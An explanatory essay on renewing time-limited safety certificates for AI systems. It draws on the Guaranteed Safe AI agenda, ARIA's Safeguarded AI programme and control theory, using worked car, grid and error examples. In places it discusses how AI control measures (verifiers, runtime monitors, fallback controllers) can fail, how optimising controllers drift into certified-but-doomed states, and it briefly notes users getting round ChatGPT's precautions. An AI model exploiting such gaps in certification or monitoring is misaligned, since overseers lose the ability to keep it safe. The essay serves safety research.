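# Renewing Time-Limited Safety Certificates: Can Repeated Verification Replace Permanent Safety?

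## Time-limited safety certificates and the proposal to renew them

A time-limited safety certificate is a checked claim that an AI system, starting from a given state, will meet a stated safety requirement for a finite period, called the certificate's window. When the window ends, the claim no longer applies, and anyone who wants to keep the system running needs a new certificate that starts from the system's state at that time. Issuing it is called renewal.

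The scheme is attractive because it requires less than permanent safety. For some simple machines, engineers can prove that suitable control can keep the system within a set of safe states forever, a property control theorists call invariance. Nobody knows how to prove this for a highly capable AI system acting in an open environment. A proof that covers the next hour or month might be easier to get, and engineers could look for another when it expires. Whether a long series of such proofs would protect people as well as a permanent one is a separate question that is harder than it looks.

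The proposal belongs to a research agenda called Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Its seventeen authors include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They criticize current practice because tests can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its precautions within a day. Testing also relies on the assumption that inputs in use will resemble those in testing. That assumption weakens the longer a system runs, and powerful AI will itself help to create situations that nobody tested.

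In place of tests alone, they want a quantitative guarantee built from three parts.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Given a state and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because some uncertainties cannot be given reliable odds. A modeller may have good statistics on how often a pump fails but no defensible estimate of how likely a particular person is to act in a given way. The model can then list the person's possible behaviours without weighting them, and the guarantee has to hold for every one.

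The specification is the formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. In the paper's definition, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy (the rule the system uses to pick its actions). The number could be the probability that nobody comes to harm.

The verifier is an algorithm that computes or bounds that number. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read is at level 10. They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

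One example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The verifier has to show that, for any sequence, the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

### What a certificate claims

A more exact form comes from the founding document of a British research programme built on the same ideas. The funder is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, and the document is its original programme thesis. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes the typical certificate there as a conditional statement: if some condition A holds of the system's state at time $t_0$, then the probability that B holds at time $t_1$ lies within a certain range. If B stands for "the specification has been violated by $t_1$",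 a safety certificate looks like this:

$$x(t_0) \in A \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr{}_m[\text{violation between } t_0 \text{ and } t_1] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } m \in M$$

Here $x(t_0)$ is the initial state, $M$ is the collection of possibilities the world model allows, and $\delta$ is the largest probability of violation the certificate permits.

Suppose an AI system balances a regional electricity grid, and its operators hold a certificate for at most one chance in a million of a blackout over the next 24 hours. That claim is relative to five things:

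- **The state.** It applies only if reserves, line loads and so on were within the stated limits at the start.
- **The world model.** It takes for granted a description of how demand, weather and generators behave. If a type of generator can fail in a way the model leaves out, the proof remains valid as mathematics and the operators have no guarantee.
- **The specification.** "No blackout" covers blackouts. A controller could drive up prices or wear out the transformers and still satisfy it.
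- **The window.** About hour 25 the certificate implies nothing at all, neither that the grid will be safe nor that it will not.
- **The probability.** One in a million is a small chance and not an impossibility, and it is the chance for one window.

Dalrymple uses "certificate" in a narrower technical sense, taken from work on certifying algorithms, which produce an answer together with enough information for a very simple program to check it. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but an untrusted AI system can do it because a faulty proof will fail the check. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such a checker would take a few hundred lines of human-written code. The search and the check could therefore in principle run again every day with little human effort. People would still have to do at least part of the auditing of the world model and the specification, and a proof checker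 cannot detect that a model has left something out.

### Deploying for one window at a time

The 2024 paper covers the renewal proposal in only a few sentences, while discussing the infrastructure around a deployed system. One option it describes is to let a verified system operate autonomously with no time limit. Another is to deploy the system for a finite period, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification for redeployment. If the verifier finds no proof in time, the system stops by default, and nobody has to show that it has become dangerous.

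Dalrymple and colleagues offer two reasons for preferring the finite period.

One benefit of a time limit is that the guarantee becomes more reliable. The paper does not explain why at that point, but a calculation elsewhere in it provides a reason. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system satisfies its specification over $n$ steps of the model. Then we should assign a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ to the system satisfying the specification in the real world. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, this lower bound is about 90% over a hundred steps and about 37% over a thousand, so the same model supports a much stronger guarantee over a shorter period.

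The other reason is that a shorter window makes verification easier. A verifier has to account for every course of events that the model allows, and these multiply with each step. With two possible developments per step, there are about a thousand courses of events after ten steps and about a million after twenty. Verifiers have methods that avoid checking each one individually, but a shorter window still leaves them less to cover.

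The proposal also includes a runtime monitor and a backup system. The monitor checks the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, so that operators can disable the system before its window ends. The backup takes over when the main system stops, because stopping is sometimes dangerous. The proposal gives the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely switch off at speed. The passage describing the proposal does not specify how long the window is, or require each certified plan to leave the system in a state from which the verifier can certify another.

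Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper who now directs the ARIA programme, later defended short windows against critics who doubted that anyone could get good enough guarantees. She conceded that it is an open question how far ahead one can verify that a policy is safe, or at least recoverable. But she argued that even fairly short guarantees could achieve a lot, and that the agenda would not be much less useful if trustworthy guarantees proved feasible only over short periods. She said a shorter window makes each proof easier but leaves less time to produce the next, so the right balance depends on the application. She also pointed to designs in which the verifier need only show that a simpler backup controller could still rescue the system, which she said takes a look-ahead of about two steps.

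The sharpest reply came from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the position paper took shape but declined to become a co-author. He likes formal tools as a complement to current practice, but he does not believe anyone can specify and verify non-trivial safety properties for the systems that motivate the agenda. He wanted to see a demonstration project because further argument on paper would not persuade him. He also complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but about current and near-future AI in general when discussing importance. Ammann does limit the scope. She thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains and does not expect it to produce safe chatbots. This answers the complaint, but only by excluding many of the applications that made the agenda sound urgent.

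He also argued, less convincingly, that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. A certificate is relative to a world model, and the proof assumes that model is correct, so a monitor is still useful for checking it. He is right, though, that the word "guaranteed" makes this easy to forget.

One reply at the time to the lack of a demonstration was that the paper was less than a year old and ARIA was already paying for projects that would serve as tests. That reply was fair then, but it is somewhat weaker now because ARIA has changed what it is testing.

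### What became of the test programme

The original ARIA thesis called for methods of training special-purpose policies with "finite-horizon safety guarantees", and for a backup policy to take over whenever verification of the main policy fails. The backup would perform less well but satisfy the specification in a wider range of situations. This plan was close to the position paper's proposal, and it had a budget and included trying the results in a real application.

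The request for finite-horizon policies was part of the programme's machine-learning strand, which ARIA cancelled in late 2025. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected, and that many of the capabilities the strand was supposed to develop would probably arrive without it. In a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that the £18m set aside for the strand has gone into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on putting powerful AI behind verifying "gatekeepers" has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The thesis still describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify together, as one possible kind of application,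 but it does not repeat the call for finite-horizon guarantees.

The programme has £59m in funding and runs until the end of 2027. According to ARIA's current web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is putting £22m into eight cybersecurity projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. ARIA dropped a planned second call for projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, but projects from the first phase continue to their scheduled end.

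There is a good case for starting with software. Ammann cites an earlier American defence programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attack by professional testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. But a proof about code typically holds for as long as the code and the hardware beneath it stay the same, so it has no time limit and doesn't need renewing. The cybersecurity projects could therefore succeed completely without testing renewal. Testing it would require something like the grid controller, whose state changes from day to day.

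### The argument in four premises

For now, then, the case for renewal has to stand as an argument. Put in its strongest form, it needs four premises.

1. *A verifier can establish safety over a short window in cases where it cannot do so without a time limit.* Dalrymple and colleagues claim this directly when they say that shorter horizons make verification more tractable.
2. *Every window ends in a state from which the operators can either obtain a new certificate or hand over to a fallback that works.* A fallback is whatever takes over when renewal fails: a shutdown, a safe mode or a backup controller. It has to work from the state the system is actually in at that moment.
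3. *The total risk, over all the windows for which the system runs, stays acceptable.* The position paper wants specifications to encode society's own criteria for risk, for example a maximum frequency per year for accidents of a given size, and ideally wants people to settle these by collective deliberation.
4. *At each renewal the world model and the specification are still adequate.* The model has to describe the system and its surroundings as they are by then, including whatever the system itself has changed, and the specification has to cover the harms that matter by then.

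If all four premises hold, a system can run under renewed certificates for as long as its operators like, at an acceptable risk, even though nobody has proved it permanently safe. The premises are largely independent, so establishing one gives little reason to believe the others. Better theorem-proving, for instance, helps mainly with the first.

The first premise is not enough, because a system can be safe in every window so far and still have no safe way to continue. Suppose a car leaves the last petrol station in a desert with fuel for 300 kilometres, and the next station is 400 kilometres away. Every 50 kilometres, starting at the station, the driver checks whether there is enough fuel for another 50. All six checks up to kilometre 250 correctly pass, and the car never runs dry during a stretch that the driver has approved. But kilometre 150 is the last point from which the car can get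 back to the station. Beyond it the driver is certain to end up stranded, even though the checks at 200 and 250 still pass. To remain safe, the car must have some way of driving on or turning back that never ends with an empty tank. Control theorists call the set of all states from which safety can continue forever the viability kernel. The driver's checks did not test whether the car was still in this set.

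## Invariant safety, and certified states with no way out

Control theory has exact terms for what goes wrong on that desert road. A system's *state* is everything about its present condition that affects what can happen next. The car's state is its position and the fuel left in its tank. A state is *safe* if it meets the specification at that moment, so a car with one litre of petrol left is in a safe state, however far away the next station is.

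At each step, a controller picks an available input $u$, and the system moves from state $x$ to state $f(x,u)$. The function $f$ is the simplest kind of world model, a deterministic one. Let $X$ be the set of safe states.

### Safe forever

An *invariant set* is a set of safe states that a system never leaves once it is inside. Whether the system leaves usually depends on what its controller does, so designers work with a slightly different idea. A *controlled invariant set* is a set $C$ of safe states in which the controller always has at least one input that keeps the system inside:

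$$x \in C \;\Rightarrow\; f(x,u) \in C \ \text{ for some available input } u$$

When a car is driving towards a wall, the states in which it still has room to stop form a controlled invariant set, because a driver who brakes from any of them will still have room to stop a moment later. But a driver who keeps accelerating will leave the set.

The viability kernel, where safety can continue forever, is the largest controlled invariant set. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann (2014), in *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, note that the safe states are in general a much larger set than the kernel. (MPC is model predictive control, in which a controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.)

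*Robust constraint satisfaction* (Kerrigan, 2000) states that a system can meet its constraints for all time if and only if it starts in an invariant set. The "if" direction is obvious. For the "only if" direction, if a system stays safe forever, the states it passes through form a controlled invariant set, because the input the controller used at each state leads to another state in the set. A system that runs safely forever on renewed certificates must therefore have been in an invariant set all along, although renewal might spare engineers the work of finding it.

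The world models that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind are more complex because they include several possible next actions by people or machines. An input then counts as keeping the system inside $C$ only if it does so for every one of those actions, which makes the kernel smaller. Outside the kernel, harm may no longer be certain, but no controller can rule it out. The models in the examples below contain no uncertainty, so leaving the kernel makes harm certain.

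### Safe for N steps

A certificate with a window of $N$ steps requires much less. The *N-step feasible set*, $F_N$, contains all states from which some plan keeps the system safe for $N$ steps. The first step of a safe two-step plan is a safe one-step plan, so every state in $F_2$ is also in $F_1$. The same reasoning applies to longer plans, and a plan that is safe forever is safe for any number of steps. The sets therefore nest, with the viability kernel, written $F_\infty$, inside all the others:

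$$X \supseteq F_1 \supseteq F_2 \supseteq F_3 \supseteq \dots \supseteq F_\infty$$

Boccia and colleagues use an example system that is simple enough to work through by hand. Its state is a single number, which we can think of as an error. The error $x$ doubles at every step, and the controller can add any $u$ between −1 and 1, so the next error is $2x + u$. Suppose that errors from −2 to 2 count as safe. Starting from 1.1, the smallest errors the controller can reach are 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and then 2.6, which is unsafe. So 1.1 is in $F_3$ but not in $F_4$. The controller can keep an error of exactly 1 at 1 forever, and the kernel runs from −1 to 1.

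In this system, $F_N$ extends to $1 + 2^{-N}$ on either side, which is 1.5 for one step, 1.25 for two and 1.125 for three. The sets get closer to the kernel but never reach it, so some errors slightly above 1 will pass the check however long the window is. In the original version of the example, only errors of up to 1 count as safe, so every safe state is in the kernel and passing a check means that safety can continue. The stricter limit does not enlarge the set of permanently safe states, but it makes the check fail as soon as the system can no longer recover.

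*Recursive feasibility*, a chapter of course notes on control, gives a general method for finding the kernel. It starts with all the safe states and repeatedly deletes every state from which every available input leads outside the current set, leaving $F_N$ after $N$ rounds. The notes apply this method to two systems, each with two state variables. In the first, the area of the set shrinks from 4 to 3.19, 2.77, 2.61 and 2.59 and then stops changing, so $F_4$ is the kernel and holds about 65% of the safe states. In the second, the area starts at 400 and is still slowly decreasing towards 64 when the program halts after 46 rounds, so 84% of the safe states are not permanently safe.

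Finite checks therefore err, if at all, by being too permissive, because $F_N$ contains the kernel. A proved invariant set lies inside the kernel, so relying on it is, if anything, too cautious. Engineers would prefer to use the kernel itself, but Boccia and colleagues describe computing such sets as typically difficult, if not impossible, for complex systems.

### Dead ends

A *dead-end state* is a state in $F_N$ but outside the viability kernel. A verifier can truthfully certify it for the present window, but the system will later violate its specification whatever the controller does. Whether a state is a dead end depends on the window length. In the doubling example, 1.1 is a dead end for windows of up to three steps, but a four-step check rejects it. A system already at 1.1 will still eventually violate its specification, even if the check rejects that state.

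A monitor that compares the state with the specification will detect an unsafe state, where the violation has already happened, but not a dead end, which still satisfies the specification.

In a risky state, by contrast, the outcome depends on chance. A car that has room to stop, but whose brakes fail once in ten thousand uses, is in a risky state and will very probably be fine. A dead end can carry no risk during the current window even though harm is certain after it. The low probability of violation stated in a certificate covers only the next window, so it does not show whether the system is in a dead end.

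### Three true certificates and a collision

Suppose a car is travelling at its top speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a fixed obstacle, on a road too narrow for it to swerve. It can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Once a second, a verifier checks whether the car can hold its speed for the next second without hitting the obstacle. The check passes whenever the gap is at least 20 m.

The first check comes at a gap of 75 m, and the car passes. It drives on at constant speed and passes again at 55 m and at 35 m. A second later the gap is 15 m, and holding its speed would take the car into the obstacle. The verifier could look for a gentler plan, but none exists. Even with the brakes fully on, the distance the car covers in the next second is

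$$20 \cdot 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 5 \cdot 1^2 = 17.5 \text{ m}$$

If the driver brakes as hard as possible from 15 m, the car hits the obstacle after 0.84 seconds at almost 16 m/s.

A car braking at $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, which here is 40 m, so at top speed the kernel consists of gaps of 40 m or more. At 35 m the car could no longer avoid a collision, and full braking would only have cut the speed of impact to about 7 m/s. The certificate issued at 35 m was still true, because the car drove for another second without touching anything. The last chance to avoid a collision had passed during the previous window, three quarters of a second after the check at 55 m, when the gap shrank below 40 m. No check took place at that moment, and the certificate then in force allowed the car to hold its speed.

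The problem might be that the verifier considers only constant speed. Suppose instead that it issues a certificate whenever at least one plan, including full braking, avoids the obstacle for the whole window. The smallest gap that passes for a car at top speed is then as follows.

| Window | Smallest gap that passes | Gaps that are dead ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 17.5 m | 17.5 m to just under 40 m |
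| 2 seconds | 30 m | 30 m to just under 40 m |
| 3 seconds | 37.5 m | 37.5 m to just under 40 m |
| 4 seconds | 40 m | none |
| 5 seconds | 40 m | none |

With a one-second window, the more thorough verifier is more permissive, because it also passes gaps between 17.5 and 20 m. Lengthening the window helps, up to the four seconds the car needs to stop. Further seconds add nothing because the car is then standing still.

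A four-second window still doesn't make renewal safe by itself. It ensures that the car is not in a dead end when the window opens, but the car may be in one when the window closes. For instance, a car that starts 85 m from the obstacle can hold its top speed of 20 m/s for the full four seconds without hitting anything, which leaves it only 5 m away at that speed. To prevent this, the check would also have to cover the state in which the plan ends.

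### Inevitable collision states

In robotics, states like these are called inevitable collision states. Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states*, define them as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot takes. If the specification is "no collision", these are all the states outside the viability kernel, including both the 15 m gap, where no certificate exists, and the 35 m gap, where one does.

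LaValle describes the same set in a textbook section, *The region of inevitable collision*, using the example of a robotic vehicle driving at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. He notes that the region is hardly bigger than the obstacle at low speeds but grows dramatically as speed increases. With the brakes of the car above, it reaches 2.5 m in front of the obstacle at 5 m/s, 40 m at 20 m/s and 160 m at 40 m/s. If a system gains speed without gaining braking power, a collision becomes unavoidable from more of the states that are still safe at the moment, and a window that was long enough may become too short.

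Fraichard and Asama applied the idea to a robot with limited sensors in surroundings it only partly knows. They wanted motions that always leave the robot some way to avoid an obstacle it has not yet seen. By this standard, a car whose headlights reach 35 m would be limited to about 18.7 m/s even on an empty road, because something could be standing just beyond the light. A one-second certificate based on what the headlights show would permit 20 m/s every time.

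Inevitable collision states are hard to identify exactly. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most proposed approximation methods are either too conservative or lack proper guarantees. Its own method adapts an algorithm for approximating the viability kernel and achieves unlimited safety in two special cases, but the paper acknowledges that unlimited safety is not possible in general.

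The problem is worse in crowds. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues observe in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that, among many people or other robots, so many states may count as inevitable collisions that a robot has to stop and wait too often. They therefore estimate the probability of a collision from each state and let the robot proceed if that probability is acceptably low. This gets the robot through the crowd, but which states are permitted, and which count as dead ends, then depends on how much risk somebody has decided to accept.

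### Why controllers approach dead ends

Dead ends matter more because controllers that optimise performance tend to move towards them. The check at the start of a window only passes or fails each plan, so two plans that stay safe until the window closes count as equally good, even if one ends with plenty of room to stop and the other ends 5 m from a wall. The controller's objective then decides between them, and it often favours the plan that uses up the margin, for example because a car arrives sooner if it doesn't brake.

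The same thing could happen to the grid controller with its 24-hour certificate. It can save money by running the batteries down before midnight and putting off recharging them. If the power stations can't meet the morning peak alone, the grid reaches midnight without a blackout but can't avoid one in the morning. The check doesn't account for how much charge remains when the window ends.

Control engineers know this problem from model predictive control, also called receding horizon control. In *Stability & Feasibility of Constrained Receding Horizon Control*, Grieder, Lüthi and colleagues explain that such a controller enforces its constraints only $N$ steps ahead, so it may drive the system to a state from which no plan satisfies them. This can happen even with a perfect model, because the controller replans at every step and the path it follows differs from the one it first planned. They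 also note that the largest invariant set depends only on the system's dynamics and constraints, not on the weights in the controller's objective. Changing the objective therefore does not move the kernel's boundary, though it can change whether the system crosses it.

Boccia and colleagues add that the closer a system is to the edge of the kernel, the larger the penalty a controller can incur by steering it back to its target. A controller that minimises this penalty may therefore keep the system near the edge.

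The course notes *Recursive feasibility* include a simulation in which a predictive controller follows a safe plan for one step and then cannot find another. The state is two numbers, roughly a position and a velocity, which must both stay between −1 and 1. The controller can change the velocity by at most 0.25 per step, and it plans three steps ahead. It starts at position −1 with velocity 1, finds a safe three-step plan and carries out the first step, which takes it to a position of about −0.10 and a velocity of 0.75. *Recursive feasibility* reports that no safe three-step plan exists from there.

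Braking as hard as possible from the start gives positions of −0.1, 0.55, 0.95 and 1.1. The first three are within the limit but the fourth is not, so the starting state is in $F_3$ but not in $F_4$. Either of two small changes avoids the failure. If the controller can change the velocity by 0.3 instead of 0.25, the simulation continues without failing. With the original limit and a starting velocity of 0.975 instead of 1, full braking brings the position exactly to 1, where it turns back.

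No controller could have saved the failed run, because it started outside the kernel. But a controller can also leave the kernel after starting inside it. Suppose we keep the same model and objective, start at a velocity of 0.975, just inside the kernel, and shorten the window from three steps to one. The objective penalises braking ten times as heavily as distance from the target. Over a single step, the penalty for hard braking outweighs the benefit of ending closer to the target, so the controller uses only about 0.09 of the available 0.25. It reaches a position of −0.06 with a velocity of 0.89, which is already outside the kernel, but the next one-step check still passes. One step later, the position is 0.79 and the velocity is 0.78, and even full braking would take the position to 1.46, outside the limits. If the controller had braked fully from the start, it could have stayed within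 the limits forever.

Some systems need only a short window. Grieder and colleagues ran 80 simulated cases to find the shortest window with which a controller could start anywhere in the largest invariant set, always have a workable plan and still settle at its target. The average was between 1.2 and 2.5 steps, depending on the set-up. But all their systems were stable, meaning they settle down if left alone, unlike a car heading for a wall.

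## When one certificate guarantees that the next can be issued

Dead ends would not threaten renewal if every successful check guaranteed that the next one could succeed too. Control theorists call this property *recursive feasibility* and have studied it mainly for model predictive control. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, dates the method to 1963. It had little influence until the 1970s, when it succeeded in chemical plants, whose processes were slow enough for the computers of the time to keep up. It is now one of the most popular modern control methods in industry.

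Each time a predictive controller plans, it needs a plan that respects the limits for $N$ steps from the state it has just reached. Such a plan is in effect a certificate with a window of $N$ steps, so the controller depends on being able to renew it. The controller usually plans again after a single step, while most of the old plan is still unused. In the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, the system runs to the end of its period and then needs to pass verification again.

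Grüne's definition uses a set of states $A$. From every state in $A$, there is a plan that respects the limits, and carrying out the first step of the controller's preferred plan keeps the state in $A$. A controller that starts in $A$ therefore always has a plan that respects the limits. The definition covers only the controller's preferred plan. If an untrusted AI system does the planning, operators need a stronger guarantee that holds for any plan that passes the check, whichever one the system picks.

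### Why endless renewal needs an invariant set

As the previous section showed, a system that stays safe forever never leaves an invariant set. If renewal can go on forever from some set of states $R$, then one such invariant set, $S$, consists of $R$ and all the states the system passes through between renewals. $S$ is invariant because true certificates cover all its states and the certified plan always leads from one of them to another. If the world model allows several outcomes, $S$ has to include the states that any of them could lead to.

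The renewal states alone need not form an invariant set. For example, if a grid's batteries are full at every midnight check but half empty at noon, the grid leaves the set of "full battery" states every day and returns by midnight.

So an invariant set still has to exist, even though engineers may not have to write it down in advance. An aircraft that can neither land nor refuel has no invariant set of flying states, so any series of certificates for it will eventually end, however good the verifier is.

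Programmers face the same problem with loops. Testing the first thousand passes through a loop does not show that the next one is safe. To prove a loop safe, they look for a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass, stays true through any single pass and implies the property they care about. The property itself is often not an invariant. In the doubling system from the previous section, the error must stay between −2 and 2, but no controller can keep it there once it reaches 1.6, because the next error will be at least 2.2. The invariant has to be the narrower range from −1 to 1.

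Every safe loop has an invariant, namely "the program is in one of the states it can reach", but a verifier can't use it until somebody describes those states in a form the verifier can check. Endless renewal has the same problem. If renewal never fails, the set $S$ exists, but nobody can cite it beforehand as a reason to expect that renewal won't fail.

### Ending every plan in a terminal set

The usual way to guarantee that the next certificate can be issued is to find one invariant set, even a small one, and require every certified plan to end in it. Control engineers call this set a *terminal set* and a rule that keeps the system inside it a *terminal controller*. The simplest terminal set is a single state in which the system can remain, such as standing still for the car heading towards an obstacle.

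The proof that this works is short. Suppose a certified plan uses the inputs $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ and takes the system through

$$x_0 \to x_1 \to x_2 \to \dots \to x_N, \qquad x_N \in T$$

where $T$ is the terminal set. After one step the system is at $x_1$. Drop the input $u_0$, which the system has used, and keep the rest, which still lead safely to $x_N$. Then append the input that the terminal controller would choose at $x_N$. Because $T$ is invariant, this last step ends in $T$ again. The result is a safe plan of $N$ steps from $x_1$ that ends in $T$, so the next check can succeed. The verifier may find a better plan, but it always has this one.

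The same reasoning works if renewal comes later. After $m$ steps, the next plan consists of the current plan's remaining inputs followed by $m$ inputs from the terminal controller. If renewal happens at the end of the window, the system is in $T$, and the terminal controller supplies the whole next plan. The guarantee also covers every plan that passes the check, whatever the planner's motives.

A terminal set changes the direction in which a finite check is wrong. In the doubling system, suppose every plan must end at an error of exactly 0, where the controller can hold it. The table gives the largest error that passes with and without this requirement. The true limit for permanent safety is 1.

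| Window | Without a terminal set | Plan must end at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 steps | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 steps | 1.125 | 0.875 |
| 10 steps | 1.001 | 0.999 |

If the check omits the terminal set, it accepts some states that cannot stay safe, but including the set makes it reject some states that could. Longer windows reduce both errors.

These refusals can greatly restrict what a system may do. If every plan for the car must end at a standstill, a one-second window rules out any speed above 5 m/s, because a faster car can't stop within a second. Grieder and colleagues point out that terminal sets tend to be small, so a system that starts far away needs a long window to reach one, and long windows take a lot of computation. A larger terminal set allows a shorter window. If the car's plan may end in any state with enough room left to brake, a one-second window is sufficient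 at any speed, but engineers must first work out the braking distances. This takes only one formula for a car, but the equivalent step is the hard part for most systems.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, use a terminal set to supervise an unverified learning controller. At each step the controller proposes an input, and a program searches for a plan that starts with this input, stays within the limits and ends in the terminal set. If the program finds one, the system applies the proposed input. Otherwise the program substitutes the nearest input for which such a plan exists. The method covers linear systems with disturbances of limited size. It plans as if there were no disturbances, but tightens the limits by the width of a "tube" around the plan. A simple feedback rule keeps the real system inside this tube.

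If the terminal set is invariant, a search that has succeeded once will provably succeed at every later step. The set of all states that pass the check is also provably invariant, so engineers supply a small invariant set and the check defines a larger one that nobody has to describe. The terminal set may instead be merely safe, meaning that a known backup controller can keep the system within its limits from any state in the set, though the system may leave the set in the process. A later search can then fail, and if it does, the system has to rely on its stored plan.

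In a simulation, Wabersich and Zeilinger applied this to a mass on a spring, with a model whose parameters were off by 20% and a window of 20 steps. The learning controller would have broken the limits within the first few steps on its own, but it stayed within them under supervision. The program changed the controller's inputs only near the edge of the safe set. The guarantee still depends on the width of the tube, which they estimated from 600 measurements. They put the probability that it was wide enough at 0.97.

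They also show how a terminal set can grow during operation. The set started as a single point, and they kept adding the states that earlier successful plans had passed through, along with everything between those states. After 115 steps it covered a significant part of the state space. This is probably the best case for renewal, since the series of certificates builds the invariant set that renewal requires. It works because the planning problem is convex, which roughly means that a mixture of two workable plans also works.

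*A Trajectory-Based Approach to Controlled Invariance and Recursively Feasible MPC* (Wafo Wembe and Saoud, 2026) goes further and uses a single finite plan to prove permanent safety for linear systems with convex limits. The method searches for a plan that ends inside the convex hull of the states it has already visited, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. That region is then invariant. Any state in it is a weighted average of visited states. If the controller applies the same weighted average of the inputs used at those states, linearity ensures that the next state is the same average of the visited states' successors, which all lie in the region.

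In one example with two state variables, they found such a region in about a second with a seven-step plan, and expanded it to the full kernel in a total of 2.7 seconds. They also use the condition in place of a terminal set in a predictive controller, so they don't need to compute anything in advance. But the condition makes each planning problem non-convex and so harder to solve, and the controller still needs an initial plan of this kind.

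The averaging step fails for nonlinear systems, but a simpler version of the idea still works. If a plan returns a system exactly to a state it has visited before, the controller can repeat that loop forever. For the grid controller, a 24-hour certificate could require the batteries to hold at least as much charge at the end as at the start. The operators could then renew it every midnight, as long as no later day was harder than the one they had planned for.

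### Invariably safe sets on the road

A car in traffic has to find its terminal set among other moving cars. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff define safety recursively: a state is safe if a collision-free path leads from it to another safe state. This is very close to what a renewal scheme needs, but the definition alone does not determine which states are safe, because any controlled invariant set satisfies it, as does the empty set. To compute safe states, they need to start from a state that is safe for some other reason.

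One method of finding safe states starts from traffic rules. If the vehicle in front has stopped, standing still behind it in the same lane is safe, because the car can stay there. The method then works backwards in time. States from which the car can reach this standstill without a collision are also safe, as are the states from which it can reach those, and so on by induction. The resulting sets are called *invariably safe sets*. If a planner checks a few seconds of driving and also requires the path to end in such a set, its safety guarantee has no time limit.

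Computing the complete sets would take too long in moving traffic, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller set of states in which the car has either enough distance to brake behind the vehicle in front or enough room to swerve into the next lane and keep a safe distance there. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of other vehicles. To account for what the sensors can't see, they place an imaginary stationary obstacle at the edge of the car's field of view.

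They also derive the time-to-react, which is the longest the car can stay on its present course and still be able to avoid a collision. For the car in the previous section, 55 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, it is three quarters of a second. A verifier that calculated this number could detect that its next check, due in a second, would come too late.

The sets are "invariably" safe only under certain assumptions. Pek and Althoff assume that other vehicles don't reverse, don't accelerate while being overtaken, and change lanes only in the direction of travel. They also exclude hardware faults and software errors. If another driver cuts in and causes a crash, they write, the self-driving car would not be accountable. That may be the right standard for assigning blame, but it is weaker than a guarantee that passengers will not get hurt. Dropping any of these assumptions shrinks the safe sets,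 which might leave the car little room to drive in dense traffic.

### Making the window long enough

Some systems don't need a terminal set if the window is long enough. The $N$-step feasible sets $F_N$ shrink towards the viability kernel as $N$ grows. If they stop shrinking at some length $N_0$, every state with a safe plan for $N_0$ steps is in the kernel, where safe plans of any length exist. A window of $N_0+1$ steps then guarantees that the next check will succeed, because $N_0$ safe steps remain after the first step of the plan, so the system is still in the kernel. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, in *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, credit this result to Kerrigan's thesis.

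The car example shows why the extra step is necessary. The car needs four seconds to stop from its top speed of 20 m/s, so $N_0$ is 4. Suppose the gap is 58 m, and the planner proposes holding speed for one second and then braking fully for three. The car covers 20 m in the first second and 37.5 m in the next three, which leaves it half a metre from the obstacle, still moving at 5 m/s. The plan passes a four-second check because the car has not hit anything by then. But after the first second the gap is 38 m, the next four-second check fails, and even with full braking the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

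A five-second check rejects the plan, because one second of cruising and four of braking take 60 m. At 58 m the car can still stop if it starts braking slightly sooner, and the longer check forces the planner to do so. A four-second check that required the car to be stopped at the end would also have rejected the plan.

This guarantee depends on renewing after one step. If renewal comes after $m$ steps, the same argument requires a window of $N_0+m$ steps, so that $N_0$ steps of the old certificate remain when the new one begins. Without that overlap, no window is long enough, because the car can hold its speed until the window closes and end up 5 m from the obstacle.

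For the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, this means that lengthening the period does not make renewal any safer if the system uses up the whole period before the next check. If twelve hours were enough to reveal whether a grid could keep going indefinitely, daily renewal would need 36-hour certificates, or 24-hour certificates with a terminal set. Overlapping certificates also lose part of the advantage of short windows, because the verifier has more steps to cover.

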